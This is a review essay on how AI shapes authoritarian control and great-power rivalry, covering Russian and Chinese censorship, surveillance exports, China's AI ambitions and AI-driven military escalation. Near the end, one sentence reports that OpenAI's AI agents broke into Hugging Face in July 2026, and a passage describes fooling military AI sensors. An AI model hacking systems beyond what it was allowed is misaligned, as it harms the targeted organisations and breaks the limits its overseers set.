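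OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local machines. Operators flooded critics' conversations with irrelevant posts, impersonated dissidents and forged American court documents. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts drew more than 300 shares or comments.

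OpenAI matched some of these claims to real posts but couldn't verify the rest. If the claims are roughly accurate, AI had not made propaganda abroad cheap or popular. Harassment may have worked better, since the reports also described dissidents who posted less or gave up.

### Russia's model of 2018

Jaclyn Kerr associates Russia with the tactic of flooding a conversation. The Russian internet was almost uncensored until 2012. After the mass protests of 2011 and 2012, the government looked for ways to influence opinion without blocking everything, because a hybrid regime draws part of its legitimacy from elections and rights and loses some of it by openly violating them.

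Russia passed vague laws and enforced them selectively. Editors who can't tell what is allowed will usually avoid anything risky. A 2014 law required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register. Another let officials immediately block sites for "incitement to extremism or riots", and they used it against opposition news outlets during the annexation of Crimea. The authorities also put pressure on owners. Pavel Durov, the founder of VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, lost his job and his shares in 2014. He said this was because he had refused to hand over users' data or block opposition pages. Meanwhile, bots, paid commenters and friendly bloggers flooded the internet with rival stories. After a missile brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine, they offered so many explanations that readers might doubt all of them.

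SORM, Russia's interception system, supports this. Internet providers install a device that sends each message to its destination and a copy to Federal Security Service (FSB) servers. Robert Morgus explains that the legal check is weak. Officers need a warrant to retrieve the contents, but they can start collecting before they have one and never have to show it to the provider or the target. They don't need a warrant for metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. Morgus argues that Russia enforces control through law, while China increasingly does so through code.

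Kerr thought this model easier to copy than China's. A government needs some broad laws, interception equipment and allies in the media, but not a national filtering system or the engineers to run one. It can also keep presenting itself as a democracy. Copying the model is easier still for former Soviet states, which have their own successors to the KGB and share legal traditions and often media with Russia. But she warned against treating the model as a finished design, because it came partly from failed attempts at stricter censorship. In 2018, for example, Russia tried to block Durov's next company, the messaging app Telegram, but knocked out many unrelated sites while Telegram stayed up.

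### From selective pressure to shutdowns

Her warning has proved more accurate than the model. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes the most comprehensive censorship the Kremlin has achieved so far, after years of failing to build it. The system uses deep packet inspection, which examines traffic closely enough to recognize and block particular services. In February 2026 Russia announced that it had blocked WhatsApp, days after restricting Telegram, according to Dawn's *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram* (2026).

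The Russian government has also been switching off mobile internet. Temporary shutdowns have been widespread since June 2025, according to the analysis site Re: Russia, and the regulator has tested "whitelists", which block everything except approved sites. By March 2026 partial shutdowns had reached Moscow and St. Petersburg. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) notes that mobile connections carry 50–70% of the country's data. Russia therefore no longer avoids broad censorship. Wright expected selective censorship to spare the economy, whereas these shutdowns need no AI and stop shopkeepers' card payments as well as protesters' messages.

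The government is pushing a state-backed messenger called Max to replace the foreign apps. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that schools had to move their communications to Max, and that some people said they couldn't open the state services portal without it. By February 2026 Max had 77.5 million monthly users, but Telegram still had 95.7 million and had lost only 280,000 since January, while WhatsApp had lost 9 million. Max lacks end-to-end encryption, which would keep messages unreadable to the company that carries them. A Russian human rights lawyer told the EU's asylum agency, EUAA, that law enforcement has access to Max, as it does to other Russian platforms.

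Kerr asked whether the Russian and Chinese models would converge, and they have since moved toward each other. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ compares Russia's Max to WeChat, the Chinese app that combines messaging with many other services, and China's police now flood conversations much as Kerr described Russians doing. The book contains early signs of this convergence. Weber mentions that Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, went to Russia to share his methods, and Morgus cites reports that Russia hired Chinese experts to help build its own firewall.

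With this change, Russia is losing some of what made the older model work. At the end of 2025 the 30 largest Telegram channels had an audience 60 times that of Max's channels, according to bne IntelliNews' *Move to block Telegram is a major escalation of Russia's digital crackdown*. Propagandists who rely on volume need a platform with readers. Regional officials complained to Pertsev (2025) that shutdowns and blocked apps had cut them off from one another and from the channels they used to follow public opinion. OSW links the tightening to the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The war explains it better than any advance in AI does, because a government at war had less reason to keep up the appearance of an open internet.

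### What China sells

Valentin Weber argues that China's model reaches other countries through three kinds of exporter.

| Exporter | Examples |
|---|---|
| State agencies | Military intelligence officers trained Sri Lankan officials to filter websites; China's police ministry helped install cameras in Phnom Penh |
| State-owned companies | CEIEC, an electronics exporter, managed a $1.2 billion project in Venezuela with 30,000 cameras and supplied facial recognition hardware to Ecuador |
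| Private companies | Firms took on filtering and surveillance projects in Iran, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and "safe city" projects in more than 100 cities worldwide |

Weber argues that private companies matter most because they pursue profit and so look hardest for new markets. Large orders from China's own police let them improve their products before selling them abroad. He adds that other governments saw from China's growth that censorship need not ruin an economy. He also says rulers wanted protection after protesters used social media in Iran in 2009 and then in the Arab Spring.

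The Venezuelan deal works out at $40,000 per camera, so most of the money must have gone on other things, such as control rooms, networks and staff, and the transfer was bigger than the camera count suggests. Ecuador bought from the same company, and in 2021 its voters elected an opposition candidate, Guillermo Lasso, as president. Two countries are too few to show whether imported surveillance changes how a country is governed, especially since Venezuela was already becoming more authoritarian. Weber measures the model's success by contracts and imitation. To show that the equipment changed politics, he would have to compare buyers with similar countries that didn't buy, before and after the sale.

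Laura Steckman writes that China hopes to lead the world in AI through partnerships and sales. In March 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk made an agreement with Zimbabwe's government on facial recognition, which could give the company cheap access to data that privacy rules would protect elsewhere. The company behind Squirrel AI, a tutoring program used in more than 700 Chinese schools, was looking for partners abroad. Steckman worries that such products will spread Chinese values, for example if a foreign company decides what pupils learn. She concedes that the full effect of the exports was unknown, and most of her argument is about what might happen.

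Her worry applies much better to language models than to cameras, because developers can train a chatbot to refuse to discuss a subject, while a camera in Harare records the same street whoever made it. Chinese standards require developers to test generative models against at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. Ryan and colleagues gave Chinese models 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship built in at several layers. A foreign school that adopts such a model may import some of these limits without choosing to. Ryan and colleagues also call China the largest exporter of AI surveillance technology and describe a state laboratory in Beijing that collects posts in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean from countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. So far this is better evidence that China watches minorities abroad than that other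 governments are adopting its methods.

### Russian law, Chinese equipment

Russia had much less to sell than China. Morgus names Protei and Peter-Service as the main suppliers of SORM technology. Protei claimed more than 300 customers in 26 countries, including Bahrain, Iraq and Tunisia, while Peter-Service had customers in Belarus, Georgia and Ukraine. Morgus also cites Kerr's count that at least nine of the fourteen other former Soviet states had copied parts of Russia's legal, technical and institutional approach to surveillance. The imitation of China that Weber documents is far less concentrated. Morgus grants that some of the resemblance to Russia may come from laws these countries already had. A security service could have extended the powers it inherited from the KGB to the internet without copying Russia.

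He thinks Russia did more through diplomacy. Since 2011, Russia and its partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional group that includes China, have promoted a code of conduct at the United Nations that would strengthen each state's control over information inside its borders. In 2018 the General Assembly passed a Russian resolution calling for more talks on such rules. Russian disinformation in Western elections may also have helped, perhaps by accident, because it made Western politicians more interested in controlling information themselves, which made Russia's position look less unusual.

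Morgus leaves open whether sellers or buyers drive the spread, and how far Russia and China coordinate. The Central Asian cases suggest that buyers have considerable influence. According to Weber, Chinese companies were replacing old Russian SORM equipment in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, so those governments kept a Russian way of organizing surveillance and bought Chinese machines to run it. Protei had installed filtering in Uzbekistan as well. Governments that mix suppliers like this probably knew what they wanted before any company approached them.

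Courts elsewhere have also adopted AI for their own reasons. Ryan and colleagues report that Brazilian courts, which have heavy backlogs, have developed or used more than 140 AI programs, and that in 2020 two Malaysian states began using software to recommend sentences. Neither case is evidence that China persuaded another country to govern as it does.

Whether sellers or rulers create the demand matters for policy. Weber wants Washington to consider sanctions on Chinese companies whose equipment contributes to human rights abuses. Sanctions could slow the spread if sellers create the demand, but rulers who want the technology because they fear protests can turn to Russian or Western suppliers. Morgus points out that many American and other Western companies make surveillance tools too. He recommends stricter controls on those exports and helping undecided countries with cybersecurity, because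 he thinks feeling insecure is part of why governments buy this technology.

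## Whether AI would favor China and make conflict more likely

Countries may copy China's methods more readily if China grows stronger, and the contributors disagree about whether AI will shift the balance of power toward China. They also disagree about whether Chinese leaders with firmer control at home would behave more aggressively abroad. The military chapters discuss a narrower danger, that AI could help turn a crisis into a war neither side wanted.

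### China's targets and its advantages

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Jeffrey Ding describes its stages.

| Year | Aim | Output of core AI industry | Output of AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) |
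| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | Over 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

The plan prompted many local governments to write their own and set up AI funds. But Ding thinks China's plans for strategic technologies usually fall short of their goals. In 2014 the government announced a $150 billion fund for semiconductors, but it had invested only $12 billion by the time he wrote, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in a single year. Government money has often gone to politically connected institutions instead of the best laboratories. Two ministries were also competing for control of AI policy.

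Chris Demchak is much more worried. She names four advantages in a conflict involving AI and thinks China leads in three. Scale means a large population and the money and data it brings. Foreknowledge means knowing what an opponent knows and can do, which China was building up by stealing data such as the US government's personnel files. Strategic coherence is the ability to set a national goal and make companies, universities and officials work toward it. Democracies still led only in speed, meaning how fast their technology companies innovate and some of their armed forces analyze information. Demchak expects democracies to remain a minority, with about a tenth of the world's people, so she wants them to pool their talent and funds in a "Cyber Operational Resilience Alliance" of about 900 million citizens.

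Her case for strategic coherence is the weakest of the three. She infers it mainly from what Xi Jinping's government announced, but Ding's account of feuding ministries suggests that such announcements are unreliable evidence. She also concedes that neither side had as much foreknowledge as it wanted.

James Lewis gives five reasons to doubt that AI will make China's model dominant:

- Few countries admire China's system of government, and Beijing relies on coercion and bribery, which cause resentment.
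- The Communist Party is losing legitimacy at home as its leaders grow more distant from the revolution.
- Innovation will slow as Xi returns to central planning.
- Military advantage depends on doctrine as well as technology, and it is unclear that China will use AI better than the United States.
- Surveillance appeals to some governments but not to their citizens, and few countries have the institutions that make it work in China.

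Lewis thought the United States would stay ahead as long as its strategy was competent. But he thought the real problem was that the country was slowing down, because federal support for research had stopped growing and it was failing to keep the Chinese students it trained.

### Who has the better data

The contributors contradict one another most directly on data. Demchak considers China's huge population and its legal and illegal collection of foreign data a major advantage. Lewis thinks this is a basic misunderstanding, because foreigners distrust Chinese services while Facebook and Google collect data all over the world. He says Facebook has 3.4 billion users. The company reported about 2.3 billion monthly users at the end of 2018, which is still far more than China's population. Lewis accepts that weaker privacy rules could help China in some fields, such as biotechnology, where companies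 can run clinical trials faster and more cheaply.

Wright agrees with Lewis about the number of users but thinks China is better placed to combine data from different platforms with government records. That helps a state predict what its citizens will do. It helps much less with industrial and military programs, many of which, Wright notes, need data from machines, an area where Germany is strong. China had largely yet to realize even this advantage in 2018, given the "information islands" that Ahmed described.

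Language models have made this dispute less important, because Facebook's users and China's tax files matter little for building one. Advanced chips matter a great deal, and Lewis made a stronger point when he described China's continued dependence on foreign suppliers. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two governments left the quarrel over chips unresolved.

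In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail them by some months. Lewis was right about who would lead, but so small a gap doesn't fit well with the slowdown he expected. China also makes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it can reasonably claim to have met its 2025 aim of leading in some fields. These models weaken his argument about China's limited appeal, because a company can build on a free Chinese model without admiring the Chinese government. But China's success doesn't vindicate central planning, since DeepSeek, one of the leading developers, grew out of a private hedge fund.

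Russia was far behind the United States and China in AI. Samuel Bendett puts its private AI market in late 2017 at about 700 million rubles ($12.5 million), when American and Chinese companies were spending billions. By mid-2019 Russians were discussing investment of around 90 billion rubles. The country had good engineers and some successes, including a face-recognition company, NtechLab, that won an international contest in 2015. It lacked venture capital and a start-up culture, so the Ministry of Defense led much of the work and planned a research town for about 2,000 people on the Black Sea. Bendett doubts that officials can direct innovation from above. He also warns that when the Russian military announces "AI" in a weapon, it may mean ordinary automation.

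### Would a more secure Party be more aggressive?

Benjamin Chang expects AI to make authoritarian rule cheaper to expand, since software could replace many of China's more than two million internet censors. He sees two ways this could damage relations with the United States. First, the more China resembles a dystopian novel, the more Americans will see a contest between political systems, and some research on European history finds that rulers feel threatened by states whose ideologies differ sharply from their own. Second, China will become harder to understand from outside, because foreign companies and universities may leave and surveillance makes American spies' work harder. Washington would then know less about Chinese leaders' intentions in a crisis, when that knowledge is most valuable.

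Chang also thinks AI could make China more assertive. China spent an estimated 18.6% more on domestic security than on external defense in 2017, and a government that felt safe at home could turn some of its attention abroad. A ruler who needs fewer people to stay in power also has less to fear from them if a war goes badly.

Kacie Miura thinks AI's effect on conflict could go either way, because insecurity has pushed Chinese leaders toward both compromise and confrontation. In the early 1990s, after the Tiananmen crackdown and during unrest in Xinjiang, they made concessions in border disputes with Central Asian neighbors, who agreed not to help separatists. At other times the Party has stirred up nationalism to make itself popular, then found it harder to back down in disputes with foreigners. If AI gave leaders better control at home, they would need neither the concessions nor the nationalism.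 They could also stop generals and local officials from acting on their own, which would make China's signals clearer and accidental crises rarer. But advisers afraid to speak would let a leader's mistakes go uncorrected.

Miura's and Chang's claims about signals are at least partly compatible. A disciplined government may send a clear message that foreigners still misread because they know too little about who sent it and why. Which effect is larger would depend on the crisis, and neither author tries to measure this.

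Rachel Esplin Odell argues that the Party is weak because its claim to rule depends on rising incomes, but further growth requires reforms that hurt state-owned companies and other powerful interests. She sees its surveillance as a sign of fear, and doubts that AI can suppress rivals inside the elite as well as it controls the public. She thinks China mostly wants trade and stability abroad to support growth, and that Western governments mistake its repression at home for a plan to overturn the international order. When they respond with tariffs and military pressure, they strengthen the Chinese hardliners who warned that the West wanted to contain China. She recommends regional trade agreements that include China, competition in development aid, and more rules for avoiding collisions at sea.

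Her account explains how hostility can provoke more hostility, but an insecure government can still threaten its neighbors. The South China Sea is the hardest case for her account. In 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over most of it, and China rejected the ruling. The Philippines faced the same Chinese ships whether China had acted out of fear or ambition.

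Rogier Creemers writes that China wanted AI mainly for domestic purposes, to manage society and find new sources of growth. He found no AI helping to make foreign policy, outside some military and intelligence work such as image recognition, and China was exporting little AI compared with Huawei's ordinary telecommunications equipment. He thought AI influenced foreign policy largely through what Washington and Beijing believed about each other's AI. Once both governments treated the technology as a contest that only one could win, they had reason to stop relying on each other's suppliers and investors. The continuing fight over chips fits this prediction well.

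None of the four papers shows that AI has already changed a decision by Chinese leaders. Chang and Miura apply general theories and older history to a future government, while Odell and Creemers interpret the existing one. Miura makes the most modest claim, and it is the easiest to defend. If it is right, much depends on one man's preferences, which makes China's conduct harder to forecast.

### Four ways a crisis could grow

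Herbert Lin discusses how machine learning programs handle inputs unlike those they were trained on. A program trained to recognize dog breeds will be useful on a new picture of a dog. If it is shown a dolphin, it may still name a breed, and the user may get no warning that the answer is worthless. Engineers have some methods for detecting such cases, but none works everywhere. Unfamiliar situations are common in war because enemies try to do what nobody expects.

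He describes four ways in which a conflict can escalate.

| Kind | How it happens | Lin's example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | One side chooses to intensify the fighting because it expects to gain | Planners trust software that has never met the enemy's tactics, overestimate their strength and attack |
| Inadvertent | One side takes a step it thinks limited, but the other sees a grave escalation | A country attacks satellites that help its enemy find conventional missiles; they also warn of nuclear attack, so the enemy expects one |
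| Accidental | An operation has effects that its commanders did not intend | A weapon mistakes reflected gunfire in a hospital's windows for shots from inside and destroys the building |
| Catalytic | A third party provokes two others into fighting | A country plants faked recordings of each side's leaders where the other's spies will find them |

The satellite example could happen without any AI. Lin argues that decision software would contain its designers' guesses about what the enemy considers intolerable, and that designers with good information on this would not have the problem. The hospital and faked-recording examples depend much more directly on AI.

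Keeping a person in charge is only a partial safeguard. Lin cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated emergency followed a robot's directions even though they had just watched it navigate badly. When it pointed them to a dark room with no visible exit, most still did not leave the way they had come in. An officer with a few minutes to decide may be no more sceptical, especially if the military bought the system to save time. Lin recommends having teams try to break military AI from the first design onward, and researching systems that can explain their conclusions.

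An enemy can also create the unfamiliar case on purpose. Martin Libicki defines hacking broadly, as a search for weaknesses in any system that let a small effort produce a large effect. Today's hackers mostly steal passwords or plant malicious code, but they could attack an AI system without touching its code, by changing what its sensors detect. If a military robot avoids streams and recognizes water by how water reflects light, an enemy could stop it with aluminum foil. The defender has to foresee every such trick because the attacker needs only one to work.

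Armies could train each machine slightly differently so that one trick would not stop them all, but this costs more and makes faults harder to trace. Libicki doesn't think hackers will replace soldiers, because someone must first obtain or study the enemy's system and then exploit the moment when it fails. AI agents can now do some of the search for weaknesses, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so such attacks are less limited by the supply of skilled people than when he wrote.

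### What the Chinese military wanted from AI

Libicki suspects that China is especially exposed, because its strategists are attracted to a single weapon that would let a weaker force defeat a stronger one. Elsa Kania describes a more practical motive, which is that leaders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) hoped AI might make up for the failings of their officers. The PLA complains that some of its officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make sound decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, PLA leaders held high-level seminars on using AI in command. One team had already given some units an advanced command system to try in 2015, and the military was reportedly working on software to reduce the workload of nuclear submarine officers.

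Several Chinese military writers expected combat to become too fast for people to follow, forcing commanders to hand many decisions to machines. Others wanted to combine human and machine judgment. Kania found too little evidence to conclude that the PLA would remove people from decisions entirely, and thought it would make that choice on practical rather than ethical grounds. She worried more about the PLA's command habits. Senior officers distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves. They may prefer a machine they think they can control to a junior officer's judgment, and the PLA could come to depend on software that its officers are too poorly trained to question.

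Lora Saalman reviewed weapons research in more than 300 recent papers and articles by researchers at Chinese universities and military institutes. She also drew on her own collection of about 2,000 works on hypersonic weapons and 1,000 on AI. Many of the papers propose neural networks to steer a glide vehicle through its final dive, when simpler controls fail because of heat, speed and uncertain airflow. Five to ten years earlier, Chinese researchers had written mostly about foreign programs and how to counter them. In the recent set, Saalman found that they built more on one another's work and less on foreign models, and only one technical study was explicitly about intercepting glide vehicles. She concludes that China may be moving from "active defense", its official doctrine of striking only after an attack, toward a stronger offense.

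The papers are good evidence of what Chinese engineers were studying, but weaker evidence of what their leaders intended. A glide vehicle is an offensive weapon, so papers about how to control one will look offensive. Saalman does not give yearly counts or explain how she classified the papers, so the size of the shift is hard to check. A weapon that can get past missile defenses also does not prove that China plans to strike first, because it would help a country that fears losing most of its missiles in a first strike and wants the rest to get through.

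Wright, like Grynkewich in his preface, thinks that China's digital systems of government would tempt an enemy to attack them. He asks what would happen in a crisis if someone switched off the systems that run Chongqing. The attacker might want only to cause confusion or slow a mobilization, but China's leaders, whose first concern is staying in power, could take it for an attempt to overthrow them and respond accordingly. This would be the inadvertent escalation that Lin describes, but with a city's systems as the target instead of a satellite, and it could worsen the security dilemma that Grynkewich warns of. China's separate, poorly connected databases may offer some protection, since no single attack would disable them all.

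### Human control, spoken and written

American and Chinese leaders have since addressed part of this problem. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese and US governments said in written statements that they would set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Their militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu notes that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

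In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the United States and China to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold it back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) also relies on Bessent's account of the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to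 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The September channel may be more useful than the November promise. A quick call could correct a mistaken belief about a satellite attack or expose a faked recording, if both sides answer and believe what they hear. The promise of human control does not define "major", and neither country can easily check whether the other's officers are making decisions or only approving what a machine recommends.
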